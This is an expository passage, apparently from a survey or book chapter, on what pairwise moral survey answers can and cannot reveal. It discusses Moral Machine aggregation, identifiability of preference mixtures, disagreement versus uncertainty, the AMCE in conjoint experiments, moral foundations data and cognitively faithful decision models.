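Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, ask how a minority fares when a system averages weights in this way. They imagine two groups, each with its own set of weights, which we can picture as an arrow. The angle between the arrows measures how much the groups disagree. If the dilemmas vary evenly in every direction, the groups disagree about a fraction of cases equal to the angle divided by 180°. The average is an arrow between the two, and the minority wins a fraction of the disputed cases equal to

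$$\frac{\text{angle between the average and the majority}}{\text{angle between the minority and the majority}}.$$

For a minority with 30% of the population, the formula gives these results:

| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputed cases the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

The minority always wins less than its 30% share, and it wins even less as the groups disagree more. This is because only the direction of the average affects decisions, and when the arrows point in nearly opposite directions, the smaller one mostly shortens the larger one without turning it.

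These figures assume everyone reports their true view. If the groups can exaggerate, Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always find a report that makes the average match its true view, whatever the minority reports. In any stable outcome, where neither group gains by changing its report, the majority wins every disputed case. When the groups are nearly opposed and close in size, there is no stable outcome. Exaggeration is less of a worry for the Moral Machine, whose users had no reason to think their clicks would control real cars, than for a system that people know will follow their answers.

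The objection is strongest if the minority ought to win in proportion to its size. When two unanimous groups disagree and their arrows are at right angles, averaging gives the minority 26% of disputes, whereas a majority vote on each case would give it none. But minorities may win much less than this in real data. In the Moral Machine data, the summary model chose differently from the majority of individual models in only 1.8% of two-option dilemmas.

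Taking the median of each weight instead of the mean makes it harder for an individual to gain by lying, but if there are two groups whose members all agree with each other, the larger group wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Choosing one person at random for each decision and following that person's weights gives each group influence in proportion to its size over many decisions, and nobody gains by lying. Economists have long found this rule unattractive because it leaves much to chance and ignores everyone except the person chosen. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) develops another proportional rule and shows that it can contradict a clear majority ranking. Feffer and colleagues doubt that any formula will reconcile groups with opposed values, and suggest giving people the chance to argue with one another before a system combines their answers.

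## What no number of pairwise answers can settle

Every method of combining people's judgments starts from their answers to pairs. Larger samples give a more precise estimate of the share of people who choose each option, but some very different populations have exactly the same shares. One reason is that some priorities about whole policies cannot be detected with questions about single cases, as Flanigan and Si showed. The shares also leave open how views are mixed in a population, whether people disagree or are unsure, how strongly they feel, which acts they would permit and how they regard risk. For each of these, a different kind of question can provide at least part of the missing information.

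### The mix of views

Suppose half of a polarised crowd ranks Programme A over B over C, and the other half ranks them in reverse. In a mixed crowd, all six possible rankings are equally common. If everyone answers without noise, every pair splits 50–50 in both crowds. An agency would want to know which crowd it serves, because B is everyone's second choice in the polarised crowd, and so an obvious compromise, but a third of the mixed crowd ranks B last.

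Asking people to pick the best of all three programmes separates the crowds, because nobody in the polarised crowd picks B and a third of the mixed crowd does. Together with the pairwise shares, these picks reveal how common each ranking is. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, use the identity

$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = p(B,C) - P(B \text{ is picked from all three}),$$

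where $A \succ B \succ C$ means ranking A first, B second and C last. The identity holds because anyone who prefers B to C either ranks B first or ranks A above B. It gives 50% − 0% = 50% for the polarised crowd and 50% − 33% = 17% for the mixed one.

Pairwise answers cannot show how common each ranking is because they supply too few numbers. Three programmes can be ranked in six ways, and the six shares add up to 100%, which leaves five unknowns but only three pairs. Thurstone's 19 offences make 171 pairs but have more than a hundred quadrillion possible rankings. For longer lists, adding picks from sets of three is still not enough. Four options leave 23 unknowns, and all their pairs and triples together supply at most 14 numbers, so researchers need a model to fill in the rest.

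*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) models each person as giving a weight to every feature of an option and answering with Bradley-Terry noise. If half the population has one set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite weights, every pair splits 50–50, whatever the weights are. One binary answer per person therefore cannot reveal the types of people in the population, however many people answer, but one choice among three options per person can. The three-option result, which the paper takes from earlier work in economics, requires that extreme weights are rare enough, that the options vary enough in every feature, and that the options people see do not depend on their weights.

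A feature that is identifiable in principle can still be hard to learn from a realistic sample. In a test on artificial users with three personality types, two of them exact opposites, learning from choices among three options instead of pairs gave a modest gain. Each user answered one question, and a program had to sort the users into types and learn what each type preferred. For the two opposed types, it predicted choices with 58% accuracy after learning from choices among three, compared with 52% and 55% after learning from pairs. For the third type, learning from choices among three did slightly worse, at 63% compared with 65%. A program that was told each user's type and had plenty of data reached 71% to 77%.

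Researchers can sometimes recover groups from pairwise answers alone if they assume the number of groups. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, consider a population with exactly two groups, each following its own Bradley-Terry model. They prove that, with five or more options, the pairwise shares determine both groups' scores and sizes in all but a vanishingly small set of cases. Five options make ten pairs, enough for the nine unknowns: four score differences in each group and the size of one group. Four options make only six pairs, too few for the seven unknowns.

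Two equal groups with opposite scores are among the exceptions. The result also depends on there being two groups. Three groups would have 14 unknowns, too many for ten shares to determine. So a researcher who finds two moral outlooks in pairwise data this way has partly assumed them.

Even complete rankings may not be enough to identify the groups in a population. In the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, each person picks a favourite, then a favourite from the rest, and so on, and is more likely to pick higher-scored options at every step. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) proves that when a population contains $k$ groups, each with its own scores, and there are at most $2k-1$ options, different sets of groups can produce exactly the same rankings. An earlier analysis had sorted Irish voters into four blocs using five options,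 which is within the limit of seven. Zhao and colleagues warn that a different set of blocs might fit those votes equally well.

Pairwise answers can distinguish the two crowds if we know which answers came from the same person. In the polarised crowd, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, but in the mixed crowd only a third of those who prefer A to B do. Asking each person both questions therefore avoids the need for a three-way question. That is an advantage if adding a third option changes how people compare the other two, as Hao and Lewis's decoy experiments suggest it might.

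Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove that two linked answers per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights in a population. They assume that people add up weighted features and that researchers can construct a question with any combination of feature differences. Chidambaram and colleagues say that each person must answer at least as many different questions as there are features, but they want to learn every individual's weights. Two answers per person can show how common each set of weights is without showing which set each person holds.

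### Disagreement or doubt

If 70% of answers favour A over B, the population may be divided, unsure, or largely without a view. These four populations all produce a 70% share:

| Population | Two people give different answers | One person changes answer when asked again | People decline to choose if they can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% always choose A, 30% always choose B | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone chooses A 70% of the time | 42% | 42% | 0% |
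| 40% always choose A, 60% have no view and guess | 42% | 30% | 60% |
| 40% always choose A, 60% lean to A one day and B the next | 42% | 30% | 0% |

Asking the same people a question repeatedly shows whether they disagree with each other or are individually unsure. If a person's answers vary, only an option to decline shows whether they are guessing or their opinion keeps changing.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out how much a single forced answer from each person leaves open. Count an answer for A as +1 and an answer for B as −1. Let $\mu$ be the average answer, $\alpha$ the share of answers that would have been refusals or ties, and $\tau$ the variance between people in their personal averages, which measures lasting disagreement. The forced answers determine $\mu$ but are compatible with any values that satisfy

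$$\alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2.$$

A 70% share means that $\mu = 0.4$, so between 0% and 60% of the answers could be hidden refusals. With a 95% share, at most 10% could be. The ambiguity is therefore greatest on contested questions, where an agency most needs to know what the disagreement consists of.

With repeats, a researcher can measure lasting disagreement directly. If $D_{\text{different}}$ is the chance that two people give different answers and $D_{\text{same}}$ is the chance that one person gives two different answers, then

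$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

Suppose a kidney question splits people 70–30, and people change their answer 20% of the time, the top of the range that Keswani and colleagues found. Two strangers would then disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Subtracting the 20% leaves 22 percentage points, so just over half of the disagreement between strangers is lasting.

This calculation assumes that a person's two answers are independent. Someone who remembers the first answer and repeats it to be consistent will look more decided than they are. Saravanan and colleagues also assume that people with no view guess evenly between the options. If guesses lean one way, as they seem to have in McElfresh and colleagues' kidney experiment, even $\mu$ mixes considered preferences with guesses.

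Researchers can average out noise, but they may want to treat lasting groups separately and ask more questions of people who have no view. Saravanan and colleagues simulated populations that called for these three different approaches but had matching forced answers. Choosing an approach from the forced answers alone worked little better than chance. The lasting groups could be identified from repeated questions and the people without a view from refusals, but choosing reliably among all three approaches required both kinds of data. Researchers can collect both from a small part of the sample.

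People may also be less sure about some pairs than others, which can also look like disagreement. In *Is Complexity the Problem?*, Si (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 84% of choices favoured KitKat over M&M's, 58% favoured M&M's over fruit snacks, and only 61% favoured KitKat over fruit snacks. If each snack had a single score, the last percentage would have to be above 84%. One explanation is that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare. But the same percentages could come from people who are all sure of their preferences, if 39% rank fruit snacks first and most of the rest rank KitKat first, M&M's second and fruit snacks last. Si finds that differences between people explain the data better than difficulty does.

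When a pair in a moral survey looks like a hard dilemma, people may simply have firm and opposite views about it. Some results rule out that explanation. If 90% prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C and only 60% prefer A to C, no mixture of people whose choices depend only on the difference between the options' scores can produce those shares, but a single person who finds A and C hard to compare could answer this way.

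### Strength of preference

The score gap in a Bradley-Terry model equals $\beta\,[u(A) - u(B)]$, where $u$ is how much a person values each option and $\beta$, as in Gölz and colleagues' model, is larger when there is less noise. The answers do not determine $\beta$ and the difference in value separately. If 73% of answers favor A, the gap is about 1, which could mean a difference in value of 2 with a $\beta$ of 0.5, or a difference of 0.5 with a $\beta$ of 2. The same share could also arise without any noise, if 73% of people always chose A. Asking each person the same question repeatedly can reveal this kind of firm disagreement, but no amount of repetition can distinguish someone who cares a lot and answers carelessly from someone who cares a little and answers carefully.

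We may still be able to recover relative strength within one person. If $\beta$ is the same for every pair, a gap twice as large means a difference in value twice as large. Response times may also help. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that they can carry information about strength that a binary answer discards, although people also answer quickly when they use a shortcut.

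Comparing the strength of preferences between people is harder. Suppose Ana values A at 1 and B at 0, while Carl values A at 0 and B at 1. If we multiply Ana's values by ten, she makes the same choices when she answers without noise, but the total now favours A by ten to one. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that different social goals need different comparisons. To find the largest total, we must know whether Ana gains more from A than Carl loses. To help whoever is worst off, we must know which of them is worse off, but not the size of their gains or losses. Ana's and Carl's own choices don't show whose gain or loss is larger, or who is worse off.

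The economist John Harsanyi proposed thinking about such comparisons as an impartial judge who imagines having an equal chance of being each person, with that person's circumstances and tastes. The judge must then decide, for instance, whether it would be worse to be Ana under Programme B or Carl under Programme A. Researchers could ask survey respondents this question, but the answers would be judgments about other people's lives, and respondents might disagree about these comparisons as much as they do about the programmes.

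Ge and colleagues show how much one comparison per person can achieve if researchers settle the problem by assumption. They describe each question by a list $q$ of the differences between the two options' features, and each person by a list $\theta$ of weights. Averaged over questions in every direction, the questions to which a person answers "the first option" point in the same direction as that person's weights. The population's average weights are therefore

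$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{c_d}\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[\,Q(q)\,q\,\big],$$

where $Q(q)$ is the share of people who choose the first option and $c_d$ is a constant that depends on the number of features. The average weights determine the average value of every option, so one answer per person is enough to find the option with the highest average.

That seems to contradict *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, which explains that populations with different total values can produce the same pairwise shares, unless the chance of choosing an option rises linearly with the difference in value. The two results are compatible because Ge and colleagues give every person's list of weights the same overall length. This assumes that everyone cares equally strongly overall, which no survey answer could confirm.

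Even with this assumption, one answer per person cannot support aims that take inequality into account. An agency might score each option by its average value minus a penalty proportional to the standard deviation, which measures how unequally people value the option. In one hypothetical town, half the people want more punishment for crime, half want less, and nobody cares about victim support. In another, half want more victim support, half want less, and nobody cares about punishment. Answers split 50–50 on every pair of sentencing policies in both towns, so they don't show which issue divides people.

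A policy that only increases punishment has an average value of zero in either town. It bothers nobody in the town divided over victim support, but pleases half and upsets half in the town divided over punishment. An agency that dislikes inequality would therefore accept the policy more readily in the town divided over victim support, but it could not tell from the pairwise shares which town it was dealing with.

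Two answers linked to the same person would distinguish the towns. Suppose one question offers much more punishment and slightly more victim support, and another offers much more punishment and slightly less victim support. In the town divided over punishment, each person accepts both offers or rejects both, while in the town divided over victim support, each person accepts one and rejects the other. Ge and colleagues prove that two such answers per person are enough for any aim that depends on how values are spread across the population.

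Asking each person for one graded answer also works, for almost any threshold between a weak and a strong preference. Half the people in the town divided over punishment would call a tougher policy much better, and nobody in the other town would. But "much better" must mean the same difference in value for everyone, so the graded question relies on the same kind of comparison between people.

### The zero point

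Ana and Ben agree that theft is worse than breaking a promise, and that breaking a promise is worse than telling a white lie. Ana thinks all three are wrong and Ben thinks only theft is, but they give the same answer to every comparison between the three acts. To find where each of them draws the line between wrong and acceptable, a researcher has to ask whether an act is wrong, at least for a few acts close to that line.

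Including "do nothing" among the options shows which acts a person thinks are better than doing nothing, but not which acts they think are required, because people often think it permissible to do less than the best. Someone may think it better to give a kidney to a stranger than to keep it, without thinking it wrong to keep it.

Health researchers had to anchor a scale of harms in a similar way. The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much healthy life people lose to each disease, gives every condition a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (a loss equivalent to death). For the 2010 edition, researchers described two people with different conditions and asked members of the public which person was healthier. The answers were enough to order the conditions and give them scores, but not to determine whether the worst condition was almost as bad as death or only a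 tenth as bad.

Some respondents therefore also compared two health programmes, one that prevented some deaths and one that prevented a larger number of non-fatal cases of a condition. If preventing 1,000 deaths does as much good as preventing 4,000 lifelong cases, the condition has a weight of 1,000/4,000, or 0.25. The researchers used these answers to convert the scores into disability weights.

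Converting scores to weights also requires an assumption about how the weight changes with the score. Suppose the programme questions give a weight of 0.1 to a condition with a score of −1 and a weight of 0.5 to a condition with a score of 1. A condition with a score of 0 then has a weight of 0.25 if the log-odds of the weight rise in a straight line with the score, or 0.30 if the weight itself does. More answers about who is healthier could not show which weight is right, but the answers to a programme question about the middle condition could.

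The programme questions also compare two options, but they anchor the scale because those options include death and different numbers of people, which the original pairs lacked. A disability weight of zero still marks only the absence of harm, not the limit of what is permissible, so a government that knows the weight of every condition must still decide which health risks an employer may impose.

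### Risk

Suppose Ana and Ben both think that saving ten people is better than saving five, and that saving five is better than saving none. They can either save five for certain or take a 60% chance of saving ten and a 40% chance of saving none. Ana saves the five and Ben takes the chance. They rank the sure outcomes identically, so no one could have predicted this difference from their rankings. The difference matters in practice because an agency choosing between rescue plans will rarely be certain how many people each plan would save.

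A researcher can measure the difference by changing the chance of saving ten until each person finds the two options equally good. Suppose this happens at 80% for Ana and 50% for Ben. If we set the value of saving none at 0 and the value of saving ten at 1, then

$$u(5) = p\,u(10) + (1-p)\,u(0) = p,$$

so saving five is worth 0.8 to Ana and 0.5 to Ben.

This method relies on the axioms of expected utility theory. A person must be able to compare any two gambles, and the comparisons must be transitive. If one outcome ranks between two others, some gamble between those two must be exactly as good as the middle one. The independence axiom requires that if gamble X is better than gamble Y, X remains better after we mix the same chance of some third outcome into both. Someone who satisfies all four axioms has a utility for every outcome, and their choices between gambles determine those utilities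 except for the zero point and the unit.

A finite survey can come close to this ideal. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) gives conditions under which estimates approach the person's one true preference as the number of binary choices grows, and applies them to expected utility. *Preference Identification* (2018) shows that any preference order that fits the answers approaches the true one, but a numerical utility function that fits them may not approach the true utilities unless researchers select it in a particular way.

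The independence axiom is controversial in ethics. Suppose two patients have equal claims to a kidney, so that giving it to either would be equally good. Independence implies that flipping a coin between them is just as good as choosing one of them outright, but many people think the coin flip is fairer. We could keep the axiom by describing the outcome as "getting the kidney after a fair draw", but redescribing outcomes weakens independence just as it weakens transitivity.

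It is also unclear what the resulting utilities measure. Ana's 0.8 might mean that she thinks saving five people is 80% as good as saving ten, or that she thinks it is half as good and dislikes taking risks with people's lives. Both explanations predict the same choices between gambles. Sen made a similar objection to Harsanyi, who used utilities of this kind to measure how well off people are.

### Values or errors

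Someone who violates the independence axiom may be expressing a value or making a mistake. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites a study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles. Some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of the answers. Armstrong and Mindermann argue more generally that no amount of behaviour can separate a person's values from their errors.

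They describe a person as a set of values $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns values into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, $p(R)$. Take someone in the health-care experiment who treated the 48 patients over the 27, the 27 over the 19, and the 19 over the 48. At least four explanations fit:

- The person wants to help those who are worse off, but a shortcut misleads them when two gains look similar.
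- The person values making exactly these choices and makes no errors.
- The person values the opposite of these choices and always does what they value least.
- The person values nothing and simply behaves this way.

Repeated questions, three-way choices and gambles do not help, because a planner can be defined to match any answer the person would give to any question. This ambiguity is worse than not knowing the zero and unit of a utility scale, which Armstrong and Mindermann regard as harmless because it does not affect which choice is best.

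When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. The last three explanations are close to that minimum because each adds only a short instruction to the description.

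The sensible explanation also has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect the absurd explanations to be simpler, though they offer this as a conjecture. They also show that simplicity cannot distinguish a sensible explanation from its mirror image, which reverses both the values and the planner. To rule out the absurd and reversed explanations, a researcher needs what they call normative assumptions about what people are likely to value or what counts as a mistake.

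One reply is that a program's length depends on the programming language, so the sensible explanation might be the shortest in a language built around human psychology. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such languages exist. But whoever designed one would have to decide what counts as a normal human value or bias, so the normative assumptions would be part of the language.

People can also say which of their choices were mistakes, but these statements are themselves behaviour, and treating them as evidence assumes that people are sincere and know their own minds. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgments about their own values can change with the order of the questions, and that people have blind spots about their own biases. Self-reports can still be useful, but a researcher has to decide when to believe them, for example only after people have seen the arguments on both sides.

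Weak assumptions may be enough, however. For example, the reversed explanation fails if people choose what they value more often than what they disvalue. Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair" and hope that a few minimal assumptions will let researchers infer the rest from data. They point to work in which a program starts from the assumption that a person is rational apart from random noise, then learns the person's systematic errors. They also note that people often agree about one another's mistakes, which suggests that people share many of the assumptions needed.

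Shared assumptions help less when people disagree about what counts as a moral error. Voorhoeve and colleagues relied partly on standard theories of justice to classify the health-care cycles as errors, but someone else could treat the same choices as evidence against those theories.

The trolley answers show how much can depend on such a decision. In the simple model fitted to the three versions, the penalty for using physical force lowers approval of the sacrifice from 72% to 51%. A researcher who considers the aversion to force a moral value would report that people are almost evenly split about pushing the man off the bridge. One who considers it a bias would use the same answers and fitted weights but remove the penalty, and would report that 72% would approve if they were thinking clearly.

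## Stating general rules from the answers

A researcher who has decided which answers reflect values and which are errors still has only a list of scores or weights. An agency that has to justify its decisions needs a statement more like "other things being equal, spare the people who obeyed the law". Researchers have produced such statements by averaging the effect of one attribute, grouping scores by moral principle, modelling how people decide, and drafting principles in words. Any of these methods can produce a statement that fits the answers well but is wrong about what people think.

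### The average effect of an attribute

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options that differ at random in several attributes, as the groups in the Moral Machine did. Researchers usually summarise the results with the AMCE, which *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) lists among the quantities they most often try to estimate. For crossing the road legally rather than illegally, it is

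$$\text{AMCE} = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\bar Y(\text{legal}, z) - \bar Y(\text{illegal}, z)\big],$$

where $z$ stands for a group's other attributes, drawn at random, and $\bar Y$ is the share of choices that spare such a group, averaged over the people answering and the groups on the other side.

In a made-up survey, every question is a choice between sparing a group crossing legally and sparing a group crossing illegally. Each group is equally likely to be young or old, and the two groups are the same age half the time. Suppose 60% of people always spare the younger group and, when the ages are the same, spare the group crossing legally. The other 40% always spare the group crossing illegally.

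| | Law-abiding group spared | Law-breaking group spared | Effect of obeying the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 60% | 75% | 25% | +0.5 |
| The 40% | 0% | 100% | −1 |
| Everyone | 45% | 55% | −0.1 |

If we asked about two groups of the same age, 60% of people would spare the law-abiding one. The AMCE is still negative, as if the public preferred to spare law-breakers, because legality decides all of the minority's choices but only half of the majority's.

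Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) raised this problem for studies of elections in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* They observe that political scientists often read the AMCE as showing what a majority prefers, and show that it can indicate the opposite even if every respondent is rational. This happens because the AMCE is based on Borda counts, which can conflict with majority preference. When every combination of attributes is equally likely, the AMCE is proportional to the difference in average Borda count between options with the attribute and options without it.

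Defenders of the AMCE reply that it was meant to measure an attribute's average effect, not majority opinion. In an election, this is the average change in a candidate's vote share when one attribute changes, which is what most research on voting tries to explain. An average effect can be meaningful even if most people experience the opposite, as when a drug helps patients on average but harms most of them. Suppose nearly all right-handed voters would choose a right-handed candidate over an otherwise identical left-handed one. A large majority would then "prefer" right-handed candidates, but the AMCE would correctly be close to zero, because real candidates are never otherwise identical and handedness would hardly affect the result.

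This is a good defence when the options in the survey resemble the options people will really face. If an agency describes patients drawn from its own waiting list, the AMCE measures how much support a patient would gain by being a non-drinker. The Moral Machine's dilemmas don't resemble any known set of crashes, so its averages can't be read this way. They also depend on how often the designers varied everything else. In the made-up survey, if 90% of groups were young, the ages would match 82% of the time and the AMCE would be +0.09, even though nobody's views had changed.

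The defence also takes strength to mean how many of a person's choices the attribute decides, which is how the AMCE weights people. But someone who uses legality only to break ties may still be quite sure that it is the right way to break them, and people usually state such a moral principle with "other things being equal". To learn how many people accept the principle, a researcher needs pairs that are equal in other respects. If questions are random and there are seven other two-valued attributes, only one pair in 128 ties on all seven, so 20,000 answers would include about 156 useful ones. It is better to write tied pairs deliberately and report the result next to the AMCE.

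### Grouping scores by principle

A researcher can also collect many examples of each kind of wrong and compare their average scores, instead of varying attributes. According to moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others developed, moral intuitions rest on concerns about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The theory also predicts that liberals rely mostly on care and fairness, while conservatives rely on all five. Most of the evidence for that prediction comes from questionnaires about how relevant each concern is to people's moral thinking.

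In February 2022, the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,598 people in the United Kingdom and 2,375 in the United States, in samples meant to represent each country. The survey used 74 short descriptions of someone violating one of the five concerns. In one, a man lied about how many days he had taken off work, and in another, a man punished his dog by leaving it out in the rain. Each person saw six random pairs of descriptions and said which violation in each pair was worse, or that they were about the same.

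The researchers who designed the survey fitted a Bradley-Terry model with an extra answer for ties, and split each violation's score into two parts:

$$\alpha_j = \mu_{f(j)} + \nu_j.$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the severity of violation $j$, $\mu_{f(j)}$ is the average severity for the concern it violates, and $\nu_j$ is the part specific to that violation. This structure combines a few hundred answers about each violation into a much more precise estimate for each concern.

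On average, people in both countries judged violations of care, fairness and sanctity to be worse than violations of loyalty and authority. But which concern an act violated explained only 38% of the variation in severity in the United Kingdom and 31% in the United States. The rule "sanctity violations are worse than loyalty violations" is therefore true on average but does not reliably predict how people will judge a particular pair. The averages also depend on which examples are on the list, because there is no agreed population of, say, disloyal acts to sample from. A list with milder sanctity violations could have produced a different order.

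The comparison between left and right depends less on this, because both sides judged the same list. In April 2023, YouGov also had 2,321 Americans compare items from the standard questionnaire in pairs, so only the material differed. The table gives the correlation between the two sides' scores, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

| | Left and right | Strongly left and strongly right |
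|---|---|---|
| Concrete violations, UK | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Concrete violations, US | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Questionnaire items, US | 0.37 | 0.05 |

Americans on the left and right mostly agreed about which of two acts was worse, even though they gave very different answers when asked about principles. As the theory predicts, people on the right objected a little less than people on the left to violations of care and a little more to disloyalty. But they still judged the care violations on the list to be worse, on average, than the disloyal acts.

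These correlations make the two sides look more alike than they would on contested issues. The descriptions were written to avoid openly political content, so abortion, for example, was not on the list. The violations also varied greatly in severity, and two groups that agree on which acts are terrible and which are trivial will have a high correlation even if they disagree about many acts in between. Finally, the correlations compare group scores, which can match closely even when people within each group disagree.

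Even so, the contrast with the questionnaire is large. One explanation is that people have to supply their own example for an abstract item. One person asked about disrespect for authority may picture a child being rude to a parent, while another may picture a soldier refusing an order. People may also choose principles that suit their politics. In either case, a researcher who asks people for their moral rules may find a disagreement that mostly disappears when the same people judge specific cases.

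### Weights on abstract features

To predict new judgments, a researcher has to specify how people combine the considerations in a case. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) does this for the Moral Machine by breaking its characters into shared features, so that a female doctor counts as female and as a doctor. Each respondent has a weight for each of 18 features, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the weighted totals into the probability of each choice.

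Each person answers too few dilemmas in one session to reveal 18 weights. Kim and colleagues therefore assumed that each person's weights come from a bell curve centred on the average for their group, such as a country. The model also learns which weights are correlated. If people who value infants highly also tend to value pregnant women highly, an answer about infants provides evidence about both weights.

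Kim and colleagues tested this on 10,000 visitors with 13 answers each. They fitted the model to the first eight answers of up to 128 people at a time and predicted the other five. The comparison models left out the features, the differences between people, or the group. The model with all three became more accurate as more people were added, while a model that treated each person separately could not, because it did not use other people's answers. They also found that visitors took longer over dilemmas where the model predicted a nearly even chance of either choice.

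The group average makes predictions possible from eight answers, but it also pulls each person's estimated weights towards the average. Someone who has an unusual view about the elderly but saw only one dilemma about age will appear fairly typical. Generalizations about the group are therefore more reliable than those about people who disagree with it.

### Finding the missing terms

Adding up weights works only if the researcher has thought of the right considerations. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, looked for missing considerations in about 15 million Moral Machine choices between two groups of pedestrians. They started with a simple model that gives each type of character a value and subtracts a penalty if saving a group requires the car to swerve or if the group is crossing illegally. They also trained a neural network,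 which can learn almost any pattern but doesn't produce a rule that people can read.

In a data set this large, the dilemmas where the simple model is furthest from people's answers often reflect oddities in the data, so they can be a poor guide to improving the model. In the worst case, 99.4% of 649 answers were to kill four people to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, the share was between 11% and 26%. Agrawal and colleagues call this noise, but chance alone could hardly produce it in 649 independent answers. A recording fault or one visitor answering many times seems more likely.

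They instead compared the simple model with the network's predictions, because the network learns from all the dilemmas together and one strange result hardly affects it. The two disagreed most when a person was crossing illegally and an animal legally. In one such dilemma, the simple model predicted that 70% of people would let the person die, because the penalties for swerving and jaywalking together outweighed the difference in value between the person and the animal, but only 30% did. The researchers added a principle that humans come before animals whatever the signal shows, refitted the model and repeated the comparison. After four rounds, the model was as accurate as the network.

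| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and jaywalking only | 63.0% |
| Values of characters only | 71.9% |
| Both | 75.6% |
| Both, with six contrasts such as human against animal | 76.0% |
| After all four rounds | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Most common answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The last row shows the highest accuracy that any model giving everyone the same answer can reach on those data. Together, the added principles raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, yet one of them corrected a 40-point error in a prediction about whether to kill a person or a pet. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether a set of rules is complete, because a serious mistake about a rare kind of case barely lowers it.

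The method also turned up patterns nobody had built into the survey, and Agrawal and colleagues tested three of them in new experiments. In one, people chose between a human and a dog, and saved criminals between 11% and 28% less often than other humans. Another concerned children who jaywalk. In a model that adds up values, if a girl and an old woman are on opposite sides, adding the same adult to each side should make no difference. It made little difference when the girl was crossing legally, but when she was crossing illegally, the extra adult usually made people less willing to save her side. Three of the four differences the researchers had predicted appeared, and they found no difference in seven of the eight comparisons where they expected none.

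Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse a child for jaywalking but not an adult who is with her. This is a recognisable moral rule, but an AMCE for legality would hide it in an average. The experiments support the pattern of choices more strongly than this explanation, since people might make the same choices because they think the adult has failed to look after the child.

Trusting the network over the data also has a drawback, because the smoothing that removes a false result about a dog and three cats would equally remove a true result about one dilemma that people regard as special. A researcher who suspects such a case has to test it on new respondents, as Agrawal and colleagues did with their patterns.

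### Simple decision rules

People may not add up considerations at all. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* reports interviews about kidney patients in which 10 of the 20 participants applied thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before using it. Some cared whether a patient had dependants but not how many. One said that the suffering would be enormous whether one child or two lost a parent.

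Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that allows for this. In the first stage, a person edits each feature, for example by turning the number of dependants into "none" or "some". In the second, the person combines the edited features. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the values of feature $i$ for two patients, one version of the model is

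$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_i \big[h_i(x_i) - h_i(y_i)\big],$$

where $p$ is the chance of choosing the first patient and $h_i$ is the editing rule, which the model learns from the person's answers. An ordinary linear model is the special case in which every $h_i$ is a straight line. The researchers also let the rule for one feature depend on the value of another.

Researchers fitted a separate model to each of 55 people from two kidney surveys, and to each of five simulated people whose rules the researchers had written. Each model learned from 70% of one person's answers and predicted the rest.

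| Model | First survey (15 people) | Second survey (40 people) | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Linear (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, the two-stage model predicted barely better than the linear one, but the two can still support quite different generalizations. For one participant in the first survey, the two-stage model was right 78% of the time and the linear model 76%, a gap well within the variation between repeated tests. Under both models, this person cared about dependants and drinking. Under the two-stage model, the first dependant also mattered much more than the second, and extra years of life mattered only for patients with no dependants.

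If the two-stage model is right, this person has no single trade-off rate between children and years of life. A linear model will still produce one, but it will be an average that depends on which patients were in the survey. An agency that used this rate to compare a parent of four with a parent of one would be relying on a view the person doesn't hold.

Tests with simulated people show that such rules can be recovered when they exist. One simulated person gave one point to the patient who would gain more years, one to any patient with dependants, and one to any patient who had waited more than six years. The two-stage model found the jumps at one dependant and at six years, which the linear model could not represent. But Cousins and colleagues took the simulated rules from the interviews, so this test does not show how many real people decide this way.

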